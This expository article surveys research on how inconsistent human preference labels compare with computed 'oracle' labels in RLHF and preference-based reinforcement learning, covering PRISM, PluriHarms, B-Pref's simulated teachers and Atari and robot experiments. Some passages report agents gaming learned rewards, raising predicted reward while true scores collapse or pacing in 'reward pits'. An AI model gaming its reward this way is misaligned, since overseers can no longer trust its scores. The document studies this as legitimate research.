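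The best evidence from PRISM is 44 pairs of ratings with the same prompt, reply and language model. The two ratings in a pair differed by 35 points on average. Some of the pairs may not show a change over time. After the first message of a conversation, participants rated two replies from the same model side by side, and a model can easily give the same reply to "thank you" twice. Someone who gave identical replies 100 and 50 may have thought that one had to score higher. The 44 pairs also cannot show how common such changes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent.

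The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. The researchers considered only three of these pairs equivalent. In one of the other four, they expected people to rate a question about what personal details a school keeps about pupils as more harmful than a question about how it records grades. Across these four pairs, people rated the prompt that the researchers considered worse more than 15 points higher in 106 cases. The total of 240 inconsistencies includes these 106 expected differences.

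The three equivalent pairs give a fairer test. On these, 29% of the paired ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. Imprecise use of the slider could explain the first figure but not the second. If each rating varied randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points, 29% of differences would exceed 15 points but only 3% would exceed 30. Some people must therefore have misread a prompt or reacted strongly to its wording. In one pair, both prompts asked how to find security flaws in an app. Their average ratings were 48 and 49, yet 22% of people rated them more than 30 points apart. In a separate survey of 15 people, about 13% rated reworded prompts at least 15 points apart.

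None of these figures measures how often a preference label would change. If a person's rating of a reply falls from 87 to 54, that reply still beats one rated 40. Someone who rates more harshly on Friday than on Monday may lower both ratings and keep the same preference. Kirk and colleagues also warn that rating on a scale takes more mental effort than ranking and so adds noise. But stable ratings do not guarantee stable choices. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people sometimes choose one option but rate the other higher.

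### Removing inconsistent people

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistent people affect the majority's verdict. This time they measured inconsistency by sorting the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and calculating how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A low ratio means that a person rated prompts on the same theme similarly. Age, education, politics and personality barely predicted the ratio, so a questionnaire could not have screened out people with high ratios.

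People with below-median ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than other people did. To see how this affected verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five people at random and called a prompt harmful if most rated it above 50. They report that removing inconsistent people flipped the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

The appendix gives a lower number. Of the 150 prompts, 17 (11%) changed verdict when the five people came only from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they came only from the less consistent half. The total is 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the published figure probably combines the two results.

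The ratio is also a doubtful measure of unreliability. Li and colleagues generated prompts at every level of harm, so two prompts about privacy can deserve very different ratings. A person who condemns everything to do with privacy therefore gets a lower ratio than one who judges each request on its details. This may partly explain why the "consistent" half gave higher ratings. If so, removing the other half replaces one standard of harm with another instead of removing mistakes. Removing any half of the participants would change some verdicts on borderline prompts, but the researchers did not compare their result with randomly chosen halves. They leave open whether removing inconsistent people would improve a reward model.

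### Absent, constructed and stable preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish between people who give inconsistent answers because they have no preference and people who construct one on the spot. The political scientist Philip Converse described the first group in 1964, after finding that many people with no opinion still answered political questions, and gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same question months later. People in the second group do respond to the content, but different aspects may seem important to them on different days. One PRISM participant gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. Stable preferences stay the same after a delay or a change of wording, and fit with the person's related opinions.

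The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 identical PRISM pairs to absent preferences, 14 to constructed preferences, four to confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled opinion. These numbers depend heavily on their judgement, because the ratings alone don't show what the participants were thinking. For example, the researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as absent preferences because they could not think of a plausible preference about such content.

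Defenders of standard reward models can reply that inconsistent answers are still informative. The Bradley-Terry model is a random-utility model, meaning it assumes that the value a person places on an item varies around an average. If someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, that is a weak preference for A, and a reward model can learn it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reply for constructed preferences, but object that random-utility models cannot distinguish them from absent preferences or from reactions to wording and order.

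Absent preferences are a less serious problem for pairwise comparisons than for ratings. A labeller who has no preference and picks at random will choose each item half the time, and the model will correctly learn that the two are equal to that person. Such answers waste effort and make other people's preferences look weaker, but they do not reverse them. The damage is greater when people without a preference fall back on a habit. Randomizing which reply appears on the left cancels out, on average, a habit of picking the left one, but not a habit of picking the longer one. A chatbot trained on labels that favour length can learn to write longer answers.

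## Labels computed from a known reward

Most experiments in preference-based reinforcement learning avoid the inconsistency of human labels by using a program to compute labels from a known reward. The main advantage is that this saves time. Lee and colleagues used up to 20,000 labels to train one simulated robot arm and repeated each experiment ten times. At four seconds per comparison, a person would need about 22 hours to label one run and 220 hours to label all ten. Labels from one run are also hard to reuse in the next, because the comparisons are between examples of the agent's own behaviour, which differs from run to run.

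A program also applies the same rule every time, so researchers can compare algorithms under equal conditions. In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues recommend computed labels for such comparisons but consider them insufficient on their own, because they don't reveal problems that arise with real people.

### The oracle labeller

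The simplest such program is the oracle labeller, which always prefers the segment with the larger partial return. In Lee and colleagues' formula, exact ties go to the second segment. This hardly matters in their tasks, where the reward changes with small movements, so ties are rare.

Researchers usually grade the trained policy by the same reward that the oracle used for its labels. A high score shows that the algorithm can recover a reward function from comparisons, but not that the reward function matches what anyone wanted. For example, an oracle that used OpenAI's hand-written backflip reward would label inelegant flips as better, and a policy trained on those labels would still score well on that reward. Lee and colleagues graded their robot-arm tasks by success rate instead, which is partly separate from the reward used for the labels.

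### Five simulated teachers

An oracle never makes mistakes, so it cannot show how an algorithm copes with wrong labels. For their B-Pref benchmark, Lee and colleagues designed five simulated teachers, each of which differs from the oracle in one respect. A single procedure produces the oracle and all five teachers:

1. If both partial returns are below a skip threshold, give no label.
2. If the partial returns differ by less than a tie threshold, answer with a tie.
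3. Otherwise, choose the first segment with probability exp(βS₁) / (exp(βS₁) + exp(βS₂)).
4. Reverse the choice with probability ε.

Here S₁ and S₂ are weighted totals of the rewards in the two segments. For a segment of H steps,

S = γ^(H−1) r₁ + γ^(H−2) r₂ + … + r_H.

When γ is 1, S is the ordinary partial return. When γ is 0.9, the last step counts in full, the step before it counts 90%, and a step ten places before the last counts 35%. The rationality constant β controls how random the choice is. When β is 0, the program picks either segment with equal probability. When β is 1, it follows the Bradley-Terry model, and as β grows without limit, it always picks the segment with the larger total. Both thresholds are 10% of the reward the current policy earns in an average segment, so they rise as the agent improves.

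Take two invented clips of a walking robot, each 50 steps long. In clip A the robot earns 0.8 per step for the first 25 steps, then slows down and earns 0.4 per step for the rest, a total of 30. In clip B it earns 0.5 per step for the first 25 steps and 0.6 for the rest, a total of 27.5. Suppose the current policy earns 30 in an average segment, which sets each threshold in use at 3.

| Labeller | Change from the oracle | Calculation | Answer |
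|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None | 30 is more than 27.5 | A |
| Stochastic | β = 1 | 1 / (1 + exp(−2.5)) = 0.92 | A 92% of the time |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Reverses the oracle's answer 10% of the time | A 90% of the time |
| Skip | Skip threshold of 3 | The larger total, 30, is above 3 | A |
| Equal | Tie threshold of 3 | The gap, 2.5, is below 3 | Tie |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Weighted totals are 4.2 and 5.9 | B |

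The myopic teacher picks B because the last 25 steps carry 93% of the weight. The skip teacher would discard a pair only if both clips earned less than 3, for example if the robot lay on the floor in both. In discussing their results, Lee and colleagues describe this teacher as skipping pairs with similar behaviour, but their formula skips pairs in which both clips earn low reward.

The stochastic and mistake teachers look alike on this pair but differ on others. The stochastic teacher would choose the worse clip 38% of the time if the gap were 0.5 and almost never if it were 10, while the mistake teacher would err 10% of the time in both cases. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), which tests a robot-learning method with both teachers and also raises the mistake rate to 15%, notes that mistakes on easy pairs produce labels that no reward function can explain. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if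 X beats Y 90% of the time and Y beats Z 90% of the time, X should beat Z 98.8% of the time, but with the mistake teacher it wins only 90%. Asking the same question repeatedly would still reveal the right order, but not with the myopic teacher, which would choose clip B every time.

A rationality constant of 1 also produces different error rates in different tasks. If a task gave ten times as much reward for the same behaviour, the gap between A and B would be 25 and the stochastic teacher would almost never err. Because rewards differ in scale, Lee and colleagues adjusted the thresholds for each task, but they kept β at 1 throughout. The stochastic teacher is therefore probably more accurate on their robot-arm tasks, where successful policies get several times more reward than on their walking tasks.

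### Results for each teacher

B-Pref has four tasks. In two, Walker and Quadruped, a simulated robot learns to walk on two or four legs. In the others, a robot arm presses a button or sweeps an object into a hole. The agents receive measurements such as joint positions instead of images. Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and PrefPPO. PrefPPO is their version of Christiano and colleagues' method with a newer reinforcement learning algorithm. They ran each combination ten times and averaged the middle half of the results. They measured normalized return for walking and success rate for the arm.

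PEBBLE did better than PrefPPO on most tasks. Both algorithms learned fairly well from the oracle, skip and equal teachers, but often did poorly with the mistake and stochastic teachers, which give wrong labels. Lee and colleagues also tried PEBBLE with the 10% allowance for random answers that Christiano and colleagues used, but it helped only slightly on Walker with the mistake teacher.

On Quadruped, which is harder than Walker, ties and skipped questions led to better policies than perfect labels did. Ties may have helped because the oracle picks a winner even when two totals are almost equal, which pushes the reward model to separate them, while a tie keeps them close. In a related test on the same task, Lee and colleagues found that asking about the pairs the reward model was least certain about produced more ties than other ways of choosing pairs, yet led to higher returns.

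Lee and colleagues plotted the myopic teacher's results but did not discuss them or report the numbers. *RIME* (2024) reports numbers for a similar experiment. It introduces an algorithm, also called RIME, that discards or reverses labels that look wrong, and compares it with PEBBLE and with MRN, another preference-based algorithm. The table shows average returns for the two walking tasks and success rates for a task in which a robot arm uses a hammer, all over five runs. On a fourth task, pressing a button, every combination succeeded at least 99.6% of the time.

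| Task | Algorithm | Oracle | Equal | Skip | Myopic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | PEBBLE | 877 | 931 | 904 | 763 |
| Walker | MRN | 914 | 943 | 920 | 882 |
| Walker | RIME | 959 | 955 | 951 | 952 |
| Quadruped | PEBBLE | 620 | 743 | 776 | 623 |
| Quadruped | MRN | 683 | 667 | 653 | 526 |
| Quadruped | RIME | 678 | 784 | 756 | 688 |
| Hammer | PEBBLE | 37% | 53% | 55% | 48% |
| Hammer | MRN | 67% | 44% | 52% | 42% |
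| Hammer | RIME | 56% | 54% | 55% | 71% |

The myopic teacher had no consistent effect, with lower scores than the oracle in five rows and higher scores in four. PEBBLE's return on Walker fell from 877 to 763, close to its average of 749 with 10% random mistakes. Most of the differences, though, are small compared with the variation between runs. Walking is repetitive, so the end of a clip usually resembles the rest, and the myopic teacher probably agrees with the oracle on most pairs. The effect could be larger in tasks where behaviour changes within a clip. End-weighted labels can also contradict one another.

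The advantage of ties and skips over perfect labels is also uncertain. PEBBLE did better with both on all three tasks in the table, as it had on Quadruped in B-Pref. MRN did better with both only on Walker, and RIME only on Quadruped. Some differences may be due to chance. PEBBLE's five oracle runs on Quadruped, for example, had a standard deviation of 194.

### All five failings at once

Lee and colleagues changed one thing at a time to isolate its effect, but a real person can be short-sighted and careless at once. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, apply all five changes to every question. Their program weights the steps by 0.9, skips poor pairs, labels close pairs as ties, chooses between the rest with a β of 12, and reverses 10% of the choices. It would choose clip B over clip A 90% of the time, whereas the oracle chooses clip A. With a β of 12, the gap between these clips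 is large enough that the random choice adds few errors.

Kim and Choi trained simulated robots for groups of 12 or 100 simulated users. Each user had a target speed for the robot and, in some tests, also a target energy use or height. The combined errors had no consistent effect on how well the policies satisfied these users. With 12 users and a standard training method, average satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1 fell from 0.341 to 0.311 on one task but rose from 0.250 to 0.309 on another.

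A likely reason is that Kim and Choi trained each reward model until it agreed with at least 90% of a separate set of oracle labels. This check would have caught reward models that the errors had badly distorted. Nobody could make the same check with real users, whose true rewards are unknown.

### What the simulated teachers leave out

People can make mistakes that depend on what a clip shows, such as missing a ball that is barely visible. The mistake teacher, however, is equally likely to err on every pair, and the stochastic teacher's errors depend only on the difference in reward. The equal teacher labels every close pair a tie, but Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) point out in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* that a non-expert may not notice that two clips are similar and may pick the wrong one.

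They designed teachers whose errors depend on the segments. One errs mostly when the two segments are similar, and another when the robot's joint torques are much larger in one segment than in the other. A third errs when the reward model predicts nearly equal total rewards for the two segments. This teacher is less realistic, because a person doesn't know what the reward model predicts.

Li and colleagues compared eight such error patterns with random errors on three tasks, using the RIME algorithm. When 10% of labels were wrong, the patterned errors led to lower returns than random ones in 20 of 24 comparisons. When 20% were wrong, they did so in only 11 of 24. The result at 10% may overstate the difference, because Li and colleagues tuned one of the patterns separately for each task and error rate. The type of error can still matter a lot. When 40% of labels were wrong on a running task,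 the average return was 309 with random errors, 270 with errors on similar segments, and 2 with errors on pairs that the reward model could barely separate.

Adding up rewards can also hide a single disastrous moment. *STRAPPER* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that drives straight but fails to avoid a pedestrian. A person would prefer a clip in which the car drives crookedly but avoids the pedestrian. If each step earns between 0 and 1, as in B-Pref's walking tasks, one terrible step can lower the total by at most 1, so an oracle might still prefer the clip with the accident. A large enough penalty in the reward function would prevent this, but somebody would have to think of it in advance. Kang and colleagues used computed labels themselves, and acknowledge that people may not judge clips by adding up rewards.

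The teachers' error rates also don't depend on how many questions they have answered. Kaufmann and colleagues note that people get tired or distracted and may start giving the same answer to every question. Tiredness could be especially harmful here because researchers cannot shuffle the questions. The last clips come from the most skilled version of the agent, so a tired labeller would make the most errors on the behaviour that matters most. But labellers may also improve with practice. Kaufmann and colleagues knew of no study that had measured fatigue in this kind of labelling.

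All five B-Pref teachers also base their answers on the programmed reward, whereas people may misunderstand the task or have a different idea of good behaviour. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) warns against treating human and computed labels as interchangeable, after one method did much worse with computed ones. In a small test described in *RIME*, five students with no robotics background compared clips of a robot learning to do backflips. Their labels differed from those of an expert-written reward nearly 40% of the time, four times the mistake teacher's error rate. This figure does not separate mistakes from different ideas of a good backflip.

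## Human and oracle labels tested on the same tasks

Labels that differ from a programmed reward do not necessarily produce a worse policy. Researchers can test whether they do by training the same algorithm on the same task with human labels and with oracle labels, then comparing the resulting policies. They usually score both policies by the programmed reward, which gives the oracle an advantage. If people want something slightly different, a policy that does exactly what they want will score lower.

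### First comparisons on robots and Atari games

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks, using either 700 human labels or 350, 700 or 1,400 oracle labels. Human labels were usually slightly less effective than oracle labels. Depending on the task, 700 human labels were about as effective as 350 to 700 oracle labels.

On seven Atari games, agents trained on 5,500 human labels generally did as well as or slightly worse than agents trained on 5,500 oracle labels, and often about as well as agents trained on 3,300 oracle labels. The clearest failure was on Qbert, where the agent trained on human labels never learned to finish the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing to watch.

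The researchers suggested three reasons for the shortfall on Atari: mistakes, differences between contractors who labelled the same run, and irregular working hours. When contractors label in bursts, many of their labels cover one narrow stage of the agent's behaviour. An oracle avoids this problem by answering immediately, so part of its advantage may come from timing rather than better judgement.

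Human labels worked better than oracle labels on two tasks. One was Ant, in which a four-legged robot learns to walk. Labellers were told to check first whether the robot was standing upright and to use speed only to break ties. The programmed reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped the agent less than the human labels did. An oracle programmed with the labellers' instructions might have done just as well, so this result does not show that human judgement was better.

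The other task was Enduro, a racing game in which the player has to pass other cars. An agent that drives at random rarely passes any, so it has little success to learn from. The contractors tended to prefer clips that showed any progress towards passing a car. Rewarding steps towards a goal is called reward shaping. Because of this shaping, the agent outperformed one trained with the same reinforcement learning algorithm on the game's actual score.

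Each human result comes from a single training run, while the oracle results are averages of five runs for robot tasks and three for Atari. Scores in reinforcement learning can vary widely between runs that differ only in their random starting values, so a human result on one task could be due to luck. The labelling was also irregular on three tasks. One of the researchers labelled two robot tasks because time was short, and a contractor on a third task did not follow the usual schedule. The overall pattern across 15 tasks is therefore more trustworthy than the result for any one of them.

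### Four reasons for a low score

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) looked more closely at why human labels sometimes lead to worse play. The agents first imitated recordings of an expert player, then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons of 1.7-second clips. Labelling all 6,800 would take about nine hours at the researchers' estimate of 750 labels an hour. The labellers were contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning, and they were told to judge only what happened in the clip.

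Across nine games, human labels led to better play than oracle labels only in Beamrider. They led to clearly worse play in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and to similar play in most of the others. Ibarz and colleagues list four possible reasons for a low score:

- The reward model does not fit the labels.
- The agent does not manage to maximize the learned reward.
- The labeller makes mistakes.
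- The labeller wants something other than a high game score.

Oracle labels avoid the last two of these problems but can still have the first two. To estimate the effect of mistakes alone, the researchers added errors to the oracle's labels at several rates and trained new agents. They estimated the contractors' mistake rate at 5–10%. Errors at these rates made little difference in most games, so random mistakes probably do not explain the poor results in Breakout and Pong.

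The exception was Montezuma's Revenge, where errors at the contractors' rate did serious damage. Points are rare in this game, so most pairs of clips contain none and reveal little about what earns them. Wrong labels may easily outweigh the few informative ones.

The 5–10% estimate is uncertain because the appendix that reports it does not explain how the researchers counted mistakes. If they counted every label that contradicted the game score, some of these "mistakes" were deliberate. The added errors may also have been less harmful than real ones, because real errors can all be biased in the same direction.

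In all three games with poor results, the contractors seem to have wanted something different from what the score rewarded. In Breakout and Pong, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The agent sometimes dropped the ball because the restart gave it an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the game does not subtract points for dying, but the contractors marked down clips in which the character died, and the agent became passive.

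### How well-meant labels create "reward pits"

Ibarz and colleagues thought that people might be most useful in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent has to explore for a long time before it earns anything. A person can recognize a promising move long before the game rewards it. The contractors tried to help by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. But their labels produced what the researchers call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour that made no progress.

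Suppose a labeller prefers clips in which the character walks towards a ladder, so the reward model learns to reward walking towards it. If walking away loses less reward than walking back gains, the agent can collect more reward by pacing back and forth than by climbing. The labeller wanted the character to approach the ladder only once, but can't express this by comparing two short clips.

Shaping had helped the Enduro agent in 2017, perhaps because an agent that keeps catching up with cars will also pass them, so it can repeat the rewarded behaviour and still make progress. In an exploration game, the agent usually has to stop what it was doing and move on.

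### Reward errors over short and long stretches

Ibarz and colleagues also compared the learned rewards directly with the true ones, adding up each over stretches of 25 steps (the length of one clip) and 1,000 steps (just over a minute of play). If a reward model were perfect, plotting one total against the other would give a straight line.

In Qbert, the model trained on oracle labels captured small differences over 25 steps, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but the model trained on human labels missed them. Over 1,000 steps, both models followed the true score well, and the results for Hero were similar. Small errors in both directions tend to cancel out over a long stretch, and long-run totals matter most for an agent that plays for a long time. Errors that always go in the same direction add up, which may be why the human-trained models for Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's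 Revenge failed to follow the score.

This comparison favoured the oracle. For each game, the researchers took the oracle-trained model from the best of several runs, but had only one run with human labels. The oracle-trained models also learned from extra labels, generated automatically by preferring the expert's play to the agent's early play. The contractors labelled new clips only about every six hours, after another 1.2 million agent steps, while the oracle labelled them every 100,000 steps.

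Even reward models trained on oracle labels could fail once they were no longer updated. The researchers froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents learned to raise the predicted reward while their game scores collapsed. In normal training, such behaviour did not last, because new labels marked it down soon after it became common.

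### Fifty people for every pair

Neither of these studies provides much evidence about the human labels themselves, because each relied on single runs and on labels from a few contractors. Metcalf and colleagues collected far more data. They trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run, and had 50 people judge every pair of clips. The 2,033 participants, from 46 countries, gave about 280,000 answers.

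People judged 200 pairs of clips per task in each of ten rounds, the first after 10,000 training steps and the last after 190,000. They could choose either clip, call a tie or answer "cannot tell", and the most common answer became the label. The researchers discarded pairs for which the most common answer was "cannot tell", at most 27 in a round. They then trained ten policies per task, each on a different random selection of 100 pairs from every round. They trained other policies on the same number of oracle labels.

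All policies trained for 500,000 steps, so they received no new labels for the last 310,000. The table shows their average normalized return, where 1 means a policy did as well as one trained on the true reward.

| Stage of training | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While labelling continued (up to step 190,000) | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Oracle | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
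| After labelling ended | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Oracle | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Whole of training | Human | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| | Oracle | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.53 |

Policies trained on human and oracle labels performed almost equally well while labelling continued, but afterwards the human-trained policies fell behind on all three tasks. On walking and running, their average normalized returns rose less than those of the oracle-trained policies. On standing, their average stayed at about 0.6, while the oracle-trained policies nearly caught up with those trained on the true reward.

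### The first round, in which human labels did better

The first round gives the cleanest comparison between human and oracle labels. The robot had not yet received information about any task, so everyone judged the same mostly random movements. In later rounds, people and the oracle judged different clips because their labels had led to different policies. Metcalf and colleagues trained policies for another 20,000 steps on labels from the first round alone.

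| First round only | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label matching between people and oracle | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Normalized return with human labels | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Normalized return with oracle labels | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

Human labels led to higher returns on every task, even though the oracle's own reward was the measure of success and 25–42% of the human labels differed from the oracle's. For running, both policies were probably still poor after 30,000 steps, because this task takes a long time to learn even with the true reward. The return of 1.01 therefore does not mean that the robot could run.

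Metcalf and colleagues attribute the better results to ties. People often saw no difference between two clips of a flailing robot and said so, while the oracle always picked a winner based on a small difference in reward. Lee and colleagues' results for the Quadruped robot support this explanation, because policies also did better when the teacher labeled close pairs as ties. But Metcalf and colleagues did not test it directly, for example by relabeling the oracle's closest decisions as ties and retraining.

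Ties also lower the label-matching figures, because the oracle never called a tie and so every human tie counted as a mismatch. A label matching of 0.58 on the running task therefore does not mean that people preferred the wrong clip in 42% of pairs. The paper concludes that human and oracle labels need not match closely to produce similar policies. That was true in this experiment, but it may not hold where most mismatches are reversed preferences, which do much more harm than ties.

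The researchers also conclude that human labels help more on easier tasks. With three tasks, such a pattern would appear by chance one time in six. The results also don't quite fit that pattern, because human labels had their largest advantage on walking, while the researchers describe standing as the easy task.

### Why human-trained policies fell behind

Metcalf and colleagues say the later gap appears because people find it harder to choose between clips once the robot is close to doing the task properly. If both robots walk well, a viewer may not notice which is slightly better, but the oracle can still compare their rewards. Two results support this explanation. Human and oracle labels matched less often on walking in the last two rounds, shortly before the policies diverged, and ties became more common again on walking and running after step 110,000.

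Other results in the same paper point the other way. Fleiss' kappa rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, which the researchers take as a sign that the comparisons were getting easier. The differences between tasks are also hard to explain. Standing had the highest agreement in later rounds and a steady fall in ties, so people seem to have found it the easiest to judge, but it also had the largest gap, at 0.35 compared with 0.11 for walking and 0.07 for running.

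Label matching over the whole of training was lowest on standing. A better explanation for this task may be that people agreed with one another but used a different standard from the programmed reward's. For example, they might have accepted a slight crouch as standing, while the formula gave more reward for extra height. In the terms used by Ibarz and colleagues, the labellers would then have wanted something different rather than made mistakes. Collecting even 50 votes per pair would not remove this difference, because the labellers would share it.

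The gap opened when labelling stopped, which suggests another possible explanation. From then on, each policy trained on a reward model that no longer changed. Small errors in the model may have done little harm while new labels could correct them, as in the Atari experiments, and more harm afterwards. Metcalf and colleagues observe that the human-trained reward models generalized less well to unlabelled behaviour. The oracle-trained models stopped changing at the same time and had less of this problem, so timing cannot be the whole explanation. Repeating the experiment with people labelling to the end would show how much timing mattered.

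It is also unclear how much worse the human-trained robots were, because the researchers scored every policy by the reward that the oracle had used and did not ask people which finished robots they preferred. This could matter, because the researchers' pictures show that the robot people had trained to walk was running, with both feet off the ground at times, yet it still earned a normalized return of 0.80 after labelling ended. The labellers had little reason to object to running, because they were following the Walker instructions of Christiano and colleagues, which put movement to the right first.

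### What a majority of 50 leaves out

Most projects collect one label per pair, but a single person's answers would have been much less reliable than the majority labels in this experiment, especially at the beginning. If there had been only two options and everyone had been equally accurate, a kappa of 0.1 would mean that each person picked the better clip about 66% of the time. A majority of 50 such people would pick it about 99% of the time. The real labellers had four options, so these numbers are only a rough guide to how much voting may have improved the labels.

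The early success of human labels therefore shows what a large crowd can achieve, and may not carry over to a single contractor. The later gap is more worrying because it appeared even though the labels were unusually clean. Asking more people about each pair would probably not have closed it.

### Training on the pairs with most agreement

If disagreement is a sign of bad labels, training only on pairs that people agreed about should help. Metcalf and colleagues tested this with the 173 usable pairs from the first round, comparing the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, and random selections of 100. Because there were only 173 pairs, the highest and lowest groups shared 27.

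| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random selection | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

The pairs with the lowest agreement produced the worst policies on every task, so agreement is some indication of how useful a label is. But the pairs with the highest agreement produced worse policies than randomly selected pairs on standing and walking, and their small advantage on running was within the variation between training runs.

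It is odd that a random mixture beat both groups, because if each label simply added its own information, the mixture would fall somewhere in between. Perhaps the reward model needs close pairs as well as obvious ones. People tend to agree when one clip is clearly better, so the pairs they agree on contain little information about smaller differences. Those pairs probably also include fewer ties, which may be why human labels did well in this round.

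The test was weak because few pairs had much agreement. Only about 30 pairs per task reached even moderate agreement (a kappa of around 0.5), so at least 70 of the 100 "highest agreement" pairs were ones people had often disagreed on. Selecting by agreement might work better later in training, when far more pairs have a clear winner.

### Comparisons on recorded behaviour

Several more recent studies use offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and never acts during training. People and the oracle therefore no longer end up judging different behaviour. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) used 12 such datasets in *Preference Transformer*. They labelled 100 to 1,000 pairs of three-second clips per dataset themselves and repeated every training run eight times, so their human results depend much less on luck than those from Atari.

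They also compared reward models. The standard model scores each moment separately and adds up the rewards. Their own model, based on the transformer architecture used in language models, can take earlier moments in the clip into account and weight some moments more than others. In the table, the scores for the maze and for hopping and walking are on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert one. The robot arm scores are success rates.

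| Tasks (four datasets each) | True reward | Standard model, oracle labels | Standard model, human labels | Transformer, oracle labels | Transformer, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 58.8 | 26.3 | 20.2 | 50.0 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking | 84.4 | 79.6 | 62.4 | 80.1 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 77.3 | 72.8 | 77.6 | 74.7 |

With the standard reward model, human labels led to lower average scores than oracle labels on all three kinds of task, but with the transformer they did about as well. Some of the usual gap may therefore come from the reward model rather than the labellers. If labellers judge a clip as a whole, a model that adds up scores for separate moments won't represent their answers correctly, even if they label carefully.

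The results behind these averages differed widely between datasets. The standard model's fall from 79.6 to 62.4 came almost entirely from the two datasets with a one-legged hopping robot. On the two with a walking robot, it did as well with human labels as with oracle labels. The transformer scored higher with human labels than with oracle labels in one maze dataset (42 against 23), but lower in another (20 against 45).

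Kim and colleagues report that their labels often disagreed with the oracle's on all tasks. In one example, the oracle preferred a robot that was closer to the goal but lying upside down, and the human labeller preferred the other one. The researchers had written instructions to rank a fallen robot lower even if it was closer to the goal, so such disagreements were intended. These instructions, like those for Ant in 2017, filled a gap in the programmed reward.

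Kim and colleagues knew the tasks well, so their labels were probably better than a typical crowd's. *Uni-RLHF* (2024), which provides software and crowdsourced labels for such experiments, warns that the set-up and the number of labellers can strongly affect the final policy when people give the labels instead of a program.

The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm can also matter. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* tested the same transformer reward model with two algorithms. CQL, an offline algorithm, did much worse with oracle labels than with human labels, while IQL gave similar results with both.

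### Labels that contradict the reward more often than guesses would

Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, found much more disagreement between human labels and the programmed reward on a task from the Adroit set, in which a simulated hand manipulates a pen. Human preferences contradicted the reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% of the time in the other.

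The researchers describe these labels as exceptionally noisy, but random mistakes alone would not be expected to produce such figures. Someone who picks clips at random will contradict the reward about half the time, and a careless labeller who sometimes pays attention will do so less often. People who contradict it on more than half of the pairs must usually be judging by something else, such as whether the hand looks steady. A fault in recording the answers could also produce these figures, as could ties if the researchers counted them as contradictions.

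The strength of this evidence depends on the number of labels. With 100 labels, random guessing would produce 60 or more contradictions about 3% of the time, and 55 or more about 18% of the time. With 1,000 labels, it would produce a contradiction rate of 55% or more less than 0.1% of the time.

Some policies trained on these labels did surprisingly well. The method that Yang and colleagues propose scored 70 on the first dataset and 89 on the second. An older method scored 76 and 75, and a third scored only 5 and 14. If a reward model had learned preferences that opposed the programmed reward, the resulting policy should have scored badly on that reward. Either the labels were more useful than the disagreement rates suggest, or much of the policies' skill came from the recordings.

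Yang and colleagues conclude that label quality was the main limit on their method's performance on this task. They base this on a separate test with a four-legged robot, where they reversed labels at random and saw performance drop as the share of wrong labels approached one half. The test shows that their method needs informative labels, but random reversals are a poor model of people who consistently judge by a different standard.

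### Measuring how much labels add to recordings

An offline agent can do well without a useful reward, because it learns to stay close to the behaviour in the recordings. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to measure this effect. Its method, VOTP, starts with only ten labelled pairs. It uses a model trained on many videos to find similar clips among thousands of unlabelled pairs, then guesses the missing labels from the ten known ones.

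Luu and colleagues tested VOTP with human and oracle labels on seven datasets, three of hopping or walking and four of a robot arm. The average score was 75.5 with human labels and 78.6 with oracle labels. On the same datasets, agents they trained with the same offline algorithm but no labels averaged 81.6 with the true reward and 54.2 with a reward of zero at every step.

The useful range is therefore about 27 points rather than 80. Within this range, ten oracle labels produced 89% of the improvement from the true reward, and ten human labels produced 78%. Human labels were still very effective, but the gap between them and oracle labels looks larger on this scale than in the raw scores.

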